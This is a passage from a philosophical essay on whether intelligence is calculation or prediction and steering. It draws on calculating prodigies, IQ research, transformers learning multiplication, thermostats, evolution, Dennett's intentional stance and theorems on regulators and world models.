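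Requiring learning would also exclude the calculator, which doesn't get better at division with use. But learning means improving, so the defender has to say what counts as better. If it means anticipating events more accurately, her definition now includes prediction, and if it means getting more of what the learner wants, her definition includes steering. She could avoid both by choosing a program that learns to prove harder and harder theorems, since whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what happens next or what anyone wants. Such a program would be a much better example for the calculation definition than a pocket calculator.

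Understanding is harder to define. Suppose a teacher who has to take 100 children to a museum in 30-seat coaches gets 3.33 on her calculator and orders four coaches. She understood that the problem called for division and that she had to round up. Both steps depend on connecting the numbers with what she is trying to do, so this sort of understanding is very close to steering. A mathematician who sees why there is no largest prime number also understands something, and she needn't have any plans for it. If the defender means the mathematician's sort of understanding, the definition can leave out goals, but the defender has to explain what the mathematician has that a machine printing the same proof lacks.

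The defender can also retreat to saying that calculation is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. This fully answers the objection, but leaves her without a definition until she says what else intelligence requires. The claim isn't obviously true either. If Hauser's cat has any intelligence, arithmetic is not necessary for it, because the cat can't add. Computation in Turing's wider sense may be necessary. Rapaport thinks that all thinking is computing, and calls this the fundamental assumption of the branch of cognitive science that treats the mind as a kind of computer. The assumption doesn't imply that all computing is thinking, so people who hold it can deny that a calculator thinks. If it is true, it is a discovery about how intelligence works, and someone who defines intelligence as prediction and steering can accept it too.

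### How calculation lost its standing

Some people distrust the third premise because they think that calculation counted as a sign of intelligence until machines could do it, and that people then changed the criteria to exclude machines. If they are right, it is unfair to use our low opinion of calculators against the calculation definition.

The history only partly bears this out. In her lecture *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston says that calculation was demoted from intellectual to mechanical work between roughly 1800 and 1970. This began with a project that used quill pens and no calculating machines. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce some 200,000 logarithms to at least 14 decimal places, and he organised the work like the pin factory in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. A few distinguished mathematicians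 chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into simple steps. Then 70 or 80 workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did millions of additions and subtractions.

Prony called these workers' methods "purely mechanical" and reported that the least intelligent workers produced the sheets with the fewest errors. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early computing engines, concluded that a real machine could replace them. People were calling calculation mechanical long before the 1870s, when the first calculating machine reliable enough to sell in quantity came into wide use.

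People also had other motives for thinking little of calculation. In Gross's (2020) interview *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, Daston explained that "mechanical" had been a slur on manual work and the people who did it since the Middle Ages. Observatories split calculations into small steps so they could hire schoolboys cheaply. Later they hired women, including college graduates at half a man's wages. Employers gave calculation to people they already thought unintelligent, which made it easy to believe that the work required little intelligence.

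The work took more thought than this suggests. According to Daston, the women who operated calculating machines for the French railways had to concentrate so hard that even an accounting chief obsessed with efficiency thought six and a half hours a day was the limit for punching cards. Calculating prodigies, once seen as promising mathematicians, did eventually become vaudeville acts. Machines made human calculators' work look more mechanical, but the machines did not come to seem intelligent as a result.

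So social attitudes did shape our low opinion of calculation, as suspected, but rivalry with machines doesn't fully explain it. The opinion may also be true, whatever its origin. Prony's remark about errors is weak evidence, because it is an employer's impression of his staff. But his project did show that people who knew little mathematics could produce difficult tables once someone else had broken the work into steps. Daston attributes the intelligence to the people who broke the work down, much as Leibniz credited the invention of good symbols rather than their routine use. Someone who admires arithmetic as much as Leibniz did can still notice that a calculator gives 3.33 when a teacher needs a whole number of coaches.

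### What a calculator predicts and steers

If intelligence is prediction and steering, a pocket calculator falls short because it assigns no probabilities to anything it will observe. When a tiler multiplies 12 by 12 on a calculator and reads 144, she can predict that 144 tiles will cover her floor. The calculator does only the multiplication, while she turns the rows of tiles into numbers and the answer back into tiles. Craik thought calculation needed both conversions to describe anything in the world.

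The calculator doesn't steer either. It doesn't rank outcomes, and nothing it does depends on how the floor turns out. If the tiler types 21 instead of 12, it shows 252, and she may order far too many tiles. An assistant who had seen the room and wanted the floor to come out right would have asked whether she meant 21.

Yudkowsky's formal measure gives the calculator a high score if we credit it with the goal of displaying the right answer. An eight-digit display can show 100 million different whole numbers, and only one is right, so each calculation counts as log<sub>2</sub>(100,000,000), or about 26.6 bits, of optimisation power. This is far more than the 10 bits the engineer needed to start her generator. Yudkowsky's rule against made-up goals removes most of this score, because "it wants to display the product" is no shorter a description of what the calculator does than "it displays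 the product".

Legg and Hutter's formula needs no such rule, because each environment comes with its own rewards. One environment in their sum rewards correct answers to multiplication problems, and a calculator connected to it would earn the full reward. A steering theorist who uses the formula must therefore credit the calculator with some intelligence, just as a calculation theorist credits it with a very small degree. The credit is small on any reasonable choice of weights, because the calculator does well only at arithmetic. A faster processor or a longer display would hardly change its score.

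## Whether skill at calculation goes with general ability

Across groups of people, skill at calculation tends to rise with general mental ability, or *g*. This might suggest that calculation is the core of *human* intelligence, even though a pocket calculator can do only sums. If it were, the two should rise and fall together, but some individuals are better at one than the other, and the gap is much larger in machines.

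### Arithmetic in intelligence tests

The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale has 15 subtests, including Vocabulary, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning and Arithmetic. In Arithmetic, the examiner reads word problems aloud and the person solves them without paper, which requires understanding and memory as well as calculation.

*Structure of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* reports that, in children with ADHD, the general factor behind their test scores predicted their arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A separate factor for working memory added 0.36. Since this kind of model treats the factors as uncorrelated, squaring the coefficients gives the share of the variation in arithmetic that each accounts for, about 37 per cent for general ability and 13 per cent for working memory. The figures might be different for children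 without ADHD.

A coefficient of 0.61 is a substantial link, but the same general factor predicted the children's reading at 0.57. The first coefficient no more shows that intelligence is basically calculation than the second shows that it is basically reading.

The link also allows for many exceptions. If the correlation is 0.61 in the whole population and scores follow the usual bell curve, people who score 130 in arithmetic would average about 118 in general ability, and roughly 6 per cent of them would score below 100 in it. These scores are on a scale like that of IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

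The Arithmetic subtest may not measure the same thing at every age. *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups* found that its scores grouped with working memory at ages 6 to 7 and 14 to 16, with perceptual reasoning at 8 to 9, and with a mixture of the two at 10 to 13. Some of this variation may be noise, but an ability whose groupings change this much with age is a poor candidate for the one that underlies all the others.

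A correlation also doesn't establish its cause. It could come from a general factor, from Thomson's overlapping abilities, or from direct connections between abilities, as in the network view in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* A child who reads better, for example, may learn more from an arithmetic book. Arithmetic could support other abilities in the same way, but so could reading or memory. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't settle how to define intelligence. The philosopher W. V. Quine noted that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same creatures yet differ in meaning.

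### Calculating prodigies

Alfred Binet published a book about professional calculators in 1894, a decade before his intelligence test. He timed two stage performers, Jacques Inaudi and Pericles Diamandi, against cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris. The best cashier was faster than both performers on short multiplications. The sample was small, but the result suggests that years of practice at a till can produce much of the skill that audiences attribute to a rare gift.

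The most closely studied prodigy since then is Shakuntala Devi, an Indian performer who never went to school. Warne (2026) recounts in *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?* that she found the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds in 1977. Guinness World Records credits her with multiplying two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds in 1980. The psychologist Arthur Jensen went to see her at Stanford in 1988 and gave her problems of his own. She took about 6 seconds on average to find a cube root, such as 395 for 61,629,875.

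Cube roots like this are easier to find than they look when the answer is a whole number. A cube that ends in 5 has a root that ends in 5. The cube of 300 is 27 million and the cube of 400 is 64 million, so the root of 61,629,875 must begin with a 3, which leaves only the middle digit to find. Whether or not Devi worked this way, knowledge about numbers can replace much of the calculation.

Jensen then tested her in his laboratory at Berkeley. Myers, Carey and Szűcs (2017) report in *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* that he gave her Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, and asked her to repeat strings of digits forwards and backwards. She also did five tasks that measured her speed. In the simplest, she pressed a button when a light came on. In others, she chose the right button out of eight, picked the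 odd one out of three lights, or said whether a particular digit had appeared in a series. She showed no exceptional general abilities compared with the many other people who had taken the same tests there.

Warne adds that her reaction times were in the normal range for college students and older adults. Myers and colleagues report that her memory was unexceptional, whereas Warne says she was very good at repeating digits forwards, which Jensen attributed to her familiarity with numbers. Jensen concluded that she relied on a huge store of facts and procedures that she could retrieve automatically from long-term memory. He thought the motivation to practise for so long probably mattered more at her level than *g* or mental speed.

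Ordinary reaction times don't prove ordinary intelligence, since button-pressing speed correlates only modestly with scores on reasoning tests. Devi was also 58 or 59, so keeping up with students was quite good. Warne, whose employer sells an IQ test, says that nobody has published a verified IQ for her. Still, if skill at calculation were the same as general ability, a woman who could outcalculate nearly everyone alive should have stood out on almost everything Jensen gave her.

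A larger study that Myers and colleagues review fits this picture. Paz-Baruch and colleagues grouped 190 high-school students by whether they were generally gifted and whether they excelled at mathematics, then gave them five speed tests. The students who excelled at mathematics were faster only if they were also generally gifted, which 53 of them were not.

Some feats involve less calculation than the audience supposes. The decimal digits of 13 divided by 97 repeat after 96 places, and dividing any other whole number by 97 gives the same digits from a different starting point, unless it divides exactly. A performer can therefore memorise these 96 digits. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* describes how Ronald Doerfler, himself a mental calculator, timed Daniel Tammet reciting the answer. Tammet slowed down at the points where someone would pass from one memorised chunk to the next.

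### Low test scores and prime numbers

Devi's general abilities were at least normal. People who calculate very well but score very low on intelligence tests pose a harder challenge to the idea that calculation and general ability are the same thing. Psychologists call them savants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that many autistic people dislike this label because of the stereotype attached to it.

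*Factors and primes* (Hermelin and O'Connor, 1990) compared one autistic young man with one control. Both had to factorise numbers and to recognise and produce primes. They made similar errors and used similar strategies, but worked at very different speeds. *Verbatim* (2006), a blog post about the research, adds that the autistic man, whom a later paper calls Michael, had no speech and no measurable vocabulary. Nobody had asked him about primes before. His mother said that when some turned up in a list of numbers to factorise, "he looked at me as if I were mad."

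Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin (1998), in *A specific calculating ability*, timed Michael to test whether he was calculating which numbers were prime or recalling a memorised list. One way to calculate whether 391 is prime is to divide it by each prime up to its square root, which is just under 20. Dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 leaves a remainder, but 17 goes in exactly 23 times, so 391 is not prime. This method takes longer for some numbers than for others, in a pattern predictable from how long each division takes. A search through memory would produce a different pattern. Michael's times fitted the division method, as did those of mathematics students, so he was apparently calculating.

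Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, finds savants' ability to identify primes less remarkable than it sounds. The largest number in the 1998 experiments was 993, which can be tested by dividing by at most 11 primes, and the last digit already shows whether 2 or 5 is a factor. The results from 1990 are consistent with dividing by only 2, 3 and 5, a shortcut that would misidentify 391 as prime.

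Welling (1994), in *Prime Number Identification in Idiots Savants*, notes that Michael had an isolated high score on the Progressive Matrices, which is related to the test Jensen gave Devi and is one of the better single indicators of *g*. Anderson and colleagues also found that he took in visual information far faster than expected from his IQ. His low IQ may therefore reflect his lack of language more than an inability to reason. He is still good evidence that someone can calculate well while failing much of an intelligence test, but calculation was not his only ability.

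In 1985 the neurologist Oliver Sacks reported what would be a purer case: a pair of autistic twins who couldn't do simple sums but exchanged six-digit primes, and later much longer ones. He said he had checked them against a book of primes of up to ten digits. Yamaguchi pointed out that far too many such primes exist to fit in a book, and Sacks replied that he no longer had the book and that it might have stopped at eight digits. Yamaguchi is inclined to believe in the six-digit primes and little beyond them. A definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on this report.

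Yamaguchi cites Howe and Smith's study of a boy with low general ability who could name the weekday of a given date. When they asked him for 1981 − 1963, he guessed 9,000 and then 3. When they asked how old he would be in 1981 if he had been born in 1963, he usually got it right. His skill was therefore not general even within arithmetic. Heavey (1997) found that memory was similarly specific in ten calendar calculators, most of them autistic. They remembered more calendar-related items than controls matched for age, verbal IQ and diagnosis, but did no better on other material.

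Other fine calculators are very intelligent. Hermelin and O'Connor write that such people range from the severely handicapped to the brilliant. G.M., the calculating champion in *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, has two doctorates and an estimated IQ above 160. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* mentions that the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway could name the weekday of a given date.

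Single cases like these can refute the claim that skill at calculation and general ability are the same thing, but they can't show how common the exceptions are. A man who can factorise numbers but cannot speak comes to researchers' attention because he is unusual, and people who are average at arithmetic and everything else don't become case studies. The cases of Michael and Devi are compatible with a correlation of 0.61, but that correlation doesn't show that the two abilities are the same.

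### Multiplication in language models

Language models are an exception of the opposite kind, since a model can do well at many things and badly at arithmetic. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) failed to multiply four-digit numbers. Both models are old, and newer ones that succeed may be using a calculator or other tool. The failure still needs explaining, because the models were so large.

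To find out, the researchers trained very small models of the same type (transformers) from scratch on 80,800 examples. A model that saw only problems and answers got less than 1 per cent of answers completely right, and one with six times as many layers did no better. Yet about 81 per cent of the individual digits were correct, and the errors were mostly in the middle of the answer.

Multiplying 8,331 by 5,015 shows why the middle digits of a product are hard to get. Working from the right, one adds the digit products in each column to whatever was carried, writes the last digit of the total and carries the rest.

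| Column, from the right | Products of digits | Carried in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 1×1 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×0 + 3×5 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 7 | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 41,779,965. Counting from the right, the first column requires one product, while the fourth requires four products and a carry that depends on six earlier ones. A person writes the carries down, but this model had to produce the digits from right to left without recording any working. Training makes small changes to a model that reduce its errors. The model soon learned the digits at either end but then stopped improving, because no small change led it towards combining everything that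 the middle digits require.

Bai and colleagues trained a second model of the same size on examples that at first included written working, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. They removed the working in stages until only the problem and the answer remained. This model got all 1,000 test problems right. They found that its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each column. They could read the running total of each column from its internal states much more accurately than from those of the failed model. As a further check, they used ordinary training and added only the task of predicting that running total, which raised accuracy to 99 per cent.

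*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the large models' failure to the habit of giving a model the digits in a single line. When the products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring positions, and a network with 321 parameters, far too small to hold a conversation, can do the multiplication that the large models couldn't. The two papers disagree about whether multiplication itself requires combining distant digits or only seems to when written in a line. On either account, the large models' trouble was specific to this task and its format.

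By contrast, in July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, with proofs in ordinary language. These systems were much larger and better trained than the ones Bai and colleagues built, and they could write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A fair human comparison would be the many mathematicians who prove theorems on paper but can't multiply four-digit numbers in their heads, and who are still considered intelligent.

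Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. In their view, neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has broad ability. By the same reasoning, success or failure at multiplication doesn't show this either. Solving Olympiad problems can't alone establish general intelligence, though it does show that a system can be good at mathematics without being good at unaided sums.

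### But the model is calculating all along

A defender of the calculation definition can object that a language model does nothing but calculate, so Llama's failure at one multiplication does not count against the definition. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word it produces. With 90 billion parameters, Llama would perform about 180 billion operations to produce each part of a wrong answer.

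The evidence about multiplication in language models counts only against the arithmetic reading, not against the view that all intelligence involves computation. The arithmetic a model carries out in order to run is different from the arithmetic it can do when asked, just as a person's brain may compute in Turing's sense while she struggles to split a restaurant bill. So the objection is correct as far as it goes.

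But the amount of computation doesn't explain the difference between Bai and colleagues' two small models either. They had the same number of layers and did the same amount of arithmetic for each digit, yet one got every answer right and the other got almost every answer wrong. Their computation was organised differently. This gives some support to those who defend intelligence as calculation but, like Newell and Simon, require the calculation to be organised in the right way. But Bai and colleagues could identify the right organisation for multiplication only because they already knew which model was getting the answers right.

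## Thermostats, evolution and steering without prediction

A thermostat is an awkward case for people who define intelligence as steering, as a pocket calculator is for people who define it as calculation. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a living room near that temperature all winter, even when it's freezing outside, a door is open or the room is full of people. This is steering, because it makes a wanted outcome far more likely, but the thermostat predicts nothing. In an old-fashioned model, a strip of two metals bends as it cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, until it closes a switch that turns on the boiler. The strip responds only to its present temperature, and would close the switch even if the boiler were broken.

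Someone who defines intelligence as both prediction and steering can answer that the thermostat only steers. But Legg and Hutter, Albus and others define intelligence by success at reaching goals and don't mention prediction separately, so they need another reason to exclude the thermostat, or they have to accept that it has a little intelligence.

### Wings without foresight

Natural selection is a more impressive example of steering without prediction. Suppose one gliding animal in a thousand has a slightly broader flap of skin, its young inherit the flap, and animals with it leave 1 per cent more offspring than the rest. After about 700 generations, half the population has the broader flap. Another small change can then spread in the same way, and eventually some descendants fly. None of these steps depends on what the flap might later become. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved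 wings without anyone or anything planning them.

Evolution's lack of foresight shows in the giraffe's anatomy. The nerve from its brain to its voice box runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up, a detour of several metres. The nerve took this path in distant ancestors that had hardly any neck. An engineer who expected the neck to grow would have rerouted it early, but the nerve lengthened as necks grew, because lengthening it a little was always a smaller change than rerouting it.

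Ned Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a table, steers without working anything out. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He granted that nobody could build it, but he was asking what "intelligent" means, so the machine only had to be conceivable. A thermostat is the same kind of machine with only two rows in its table, one for a cold room and one for a warm one.

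### Anything can have a goal

All this assumes that the thermostat has a goal, but it is hard to say which things have goals. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of a stone and 0 to every other history, the stone has maximised its utility. We can do the same for a drunk, a cloud or a broken thermostat. If every object steers perfectly towards whatever it ends up doing, the word "steering" no longer distinguishes anything.

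Even plain inconsistency doesn't rule out a goal. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization* that one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. He says one can't interpret evolution as optimising during such a cycle unless the intermediate stages are valuable in themselves. But an interpreter can always claim that they are.

In a comment on the post, Robin Hanson objected that any behaviour might count as optimising some preferences, and found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences to something is justified only if it helps us predict outcomes in advance, or at least makes some more surprising than others. We also tend to assume that a thing's preferences last longer than the time we spend watching it. The stone's made-up utility function fails Yudkowsky's test because nobody could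 write it down until the stone had finished.

Someone who thinks that a thermostat "wants" 20 degrees can correctly predict what will happen to the room after a window has been open for ten minutes. But by Yudkowsky's rule about shorter descriptions, she gains very little, because "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above" is just as short.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, built a theory of belief on this kind of prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from what its designer meant it to do, which is how most of us know when an alarm clock will ring. We can also adopt what he called the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Chess players use this stance to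 predict an opponent's move, because the opponent may have dozens of legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen good ones.

Dennett raised the problem of made-up goals himself, using the lectern he was standing at as an example. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should keep still, and it does. He excluded the lectern because treating it as having beliefs and desires adds no predictive power. We already knew it would do nothing, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

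On his account, having beliefs is simply being something whose behavior we can predict reliably and in great detail by this method. He considered the thermostat nearly the simplest case worth discussing, and one might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. John McCarthy credited his own thermostat with only three beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or just right, according to a story by the philosopher John Searle that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints.

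Dennett thought even this was too much, since a thermostat has no concept of heat. Connected to different equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, until it is hard to interpret its states as being about anything except the warmth of its room. On this view, belief comes in degrees, and an ordinary thermostat is at the very bottom. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends applying the same approach to agency, by asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of whether it is one.

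Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, used Dennett's idea to complete McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), he defines a goal-achieving system as one that is more usefully understood by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. His example is the thermostat. Matuschak explains in *Rich Sutton* that a resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

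This makes having a goal depend on how an observer views the system. If intelligence is an ability to achieve goals, the thermostat has some intelligence for the woman in the armchair and loses it when she starts to repair it. Dennett wanted to avoid this because he thought it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. He wrote that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

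Dennett defended this with an example from Robert Nozick, in which Martians predict everything we do from the movements of particles. He argued that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market is much the same. Martians who tracked only the particles wouldn't see what those movements have in common.

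This reply works well for stockbrokers but not for thermostats. Everything a thermostat does has the same simple physical description, so a technician who ignores its "goal" misses nothing. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, made this into a rule called the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, a simple reflex explains everything, so we don't need to say it wants food. But if an animal gets food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells, getting food is all that those episodes share, so explaining them by a want for food meets the condition.

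Bennett's rule classifies thermostats as most people would want, and the result doesn't depend on the observer. But it also makes goals a matter of degree, as he admitted, and it concerns how varied a thing's behavior is, not whether it predicts outcomes.

### Bottle caps, balls and trees

Another way to recognise steering is to compare what happens with and without the thing in question. If someone removes a thermostat in January, for example, the room gets much colder. The AI researcher Daniel Filan showed in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that this test also counts things that don't steer. Without a cap, the water in a bottle would soon spill or evaporate, so a bottle cap passes the test. But the cap is just a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the steering.

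Filan, who credits the example largely to Abram Demski, didn't find it very compelling. It is simpler to describe a cap as a piece of rigid material than as something with a goal, so Yudkowsky's rule already excludes it. Filan thought his liver was a better example, because livers are complicated. He couldn't earn any money without it, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer, but it isn't trying to increase his bank balance.

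He later noticed that the test also fails in the opposite direction, and gave examples in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. To illustrate with a thermostat, suppose a landlord installs a second one that takes over only if the first stops working. Removing the first would now make no difference to the room's temperature, even though only the first has been controlling it.

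Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to how a thing works inside, and wrote in a later review of his post that, as far as he knew, nobody had found such a definition. If he is right, results alone can't identify steering, and people who define intelligence by inner workings have a point about steering, the term their opponents prefer.

Alex Flint tried to answer Filan without examining a system's internal workings. In *The ground of optimization*, he defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even when disturbed. The bottle cap doesn't qualify, because nothing brings back a drop of water that gets out. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because a push permanently changes its orbit. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between an asteroid, which won't correct its course if we nudge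 it, and a tiger, which will follow us if we dodge.

Some calculations also count as steering by Flint's test. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the guess from 1.4 to 3 while the program is running, it still reaches 1.41421356, though changing the guess to a negative number would lead it to the negative root instead.

A house with a thermostat passes Flint's test for optimisation, since it warms up again after someone shuts the window. A ball in a valley also passes, since it rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it. Flint accepts this, and he wasn't defining intelligence. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree and compares systems by how many kinds of disturbance they survive. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over a fence, which gravity can't do. A tree keeps growing after it loses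 its branches, and many trees will sprout again from a stump. A thermostat copes with draughts and sunshine, but a candle under its sensor will make it switch off the heating while the house is cold.

He also asks how easy it is to change a system's target. Turning the dial makes the thermostat aim for 18 degrees, whereas changing where the ball comes to rest requires digging, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells. This is a real difference between a thermostat and a ball, but it is less clear that it has much to do with intelligence. By this measure the thermostat ranks above the tree, and a person isn't less intelligent because she can't easily be talked out of her goals.

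### Why evolution scores zero

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, so an intelligent system must steer outcomes in many domains and use few resources to do it. A thermostat is quite efficient. If the room could otherwise be at any temperature from 0 to 40 degrees, and the thermostat keeps it within half a degree of 20, it has confined the temperature to one fortieth of the range, or about 5.3 bits of optimisation, with only a metal strip and a switch. It doesn't meet the definition because it can control only temperature.

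Evolution can solve many kinds of design problems, but it does so inefficiently. Yudkowsky points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can do the other's work, but evolution produced both animals. An engineer can reject a bad wing design after a few minutes' thought, while natural selection eliminates one only after animals are born with it and die. Yudkowsky therefore calls evolution the limiting case of design with no intelligence.

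If blind guessing scores zero, then zero seems too low for evolution, even by Yudkowsky's own standards. Suppose someone has to match a hidden string of 100 binary digits. By guessing blindly, she would need about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts on average. If she instead started with half the digits wrong, changed one at random each time, and kept the change only if it improved the match, she would need about 450. This second method is natural selection at its simplest. Real genes interact, so improvements don't always come one at a time, but Yudkowsky says in *Optimization* that selection accumulates complexity because it doesn't retain mutations by chance.

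The demand for economy explains why foresight matters. Every experiment evolution runs uses up lives, while an agent that can predict can run many of its experiments with almost no resources. So a definition that mentions only steering and economy may still favour prediction.

### The good regulator theorem

Perhaps nothing can steer really well without predicting. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title were literally true, a good enough thermostat would have to contain a model of the house.

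In their set-up, a regulator observes the state of a system and responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability. A room reaches 20 degrees if the heating is on in cold weather or off in mild weather, 12 degrees if it is off in cold weather, and 28 degrees if it is on in mild weather. A regulator that always sets the heating correctly gets 20 degrees every time, so the entropy is zero. One that sets it wrongly a tenth of the time, at random, gets all three temperatures, with an entropy of about 0.57 bits.

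Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, such as by turning the heating on when it is cold and off when it is mild. They called this correspondence between states and responses a model of the system.

The theorem requires only a very minimal sort of model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a regulator could meet the requirement by giving the same response to every state. If a house is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees without heating in any weather, the best regulator is a switch stuck at "off", and by this standard the switch is a model of the weather. The theorem also doesn't require the regulator to achieve what anyone wants. Entropy measures only variation, so holding the room at a steady 35 degrees is as good as holding it at 20.

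An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not to the weather, so it isn't the kind of regulator that Conant and Ashby described. It can act only after the room has begun to get cold, so it can't completely remove the variation in temperature. Their theorem would apply to a device that measured the weather and switched the heating accordingly, but the device's "model" would be a table with two rows, which wouldn't predict what happens if the heating stays off.

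### Finding a world model in an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a much stronger result about agents that can achieve many goals. They wanted to know whether such agents could work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal picture of its surroundings.

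*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "world model" for many different things. Richens and colleagues define it as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
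- The probabilities don't change over time.
- There are at least two possible actions, and the agent doesn't choose between them at random.
- The agent is competent at every goal with up to *n* steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, including goals that offer a choice between two sequences. Competent means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

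Someone who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can therefore work out how the environment behaves. Suppose a robot often has to push a sticky door, which opens seven times in ten. An examiner asks it to push the door 100 times and lets it choose one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first move, so she can see which one the robot picks. The robot can't influence the door, so it does best by choosing the likelier goal. When *r* is 10, it chooses "more than". She raises *r* one step at a time, and at 70 an ideal robot switches to "at most". From the switch, she learns that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

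A less than ideal robot may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. If the true probability is *p*, the error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the sticky door, the choices of an agent that does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps reveal the probability to within about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 for an agent that does only 10 per cent as well as possible. If the goals are long enough, even the choices of an agent that usually fails must contain very accurate information about its world.

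Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this on a simulated agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent broke their assumptions because there were always some goals it failed completely. They could still recover the probabilities with a small average error because the agent performed well enough on average, and the error fell as it learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, and shows that less general agents also reveal a model.

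This differs from Savage's theorem, which derives beliefs from consistent preferences, whether or not those beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to find beliefs and a utility function that fit an agent acting purely at random. They instead start from the agent's competence and recover the facts about its environment. Inventing goals to fit the agent's behavior doesn't work here, because the agent has to succeed at goals that someone else gives it.

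### Why a thermostat needs no model

A thermostat doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Its dial has a few dozen temperature settings, but no setting makes it warm the bedroom and then the study, or choose between two sequences of tasks.

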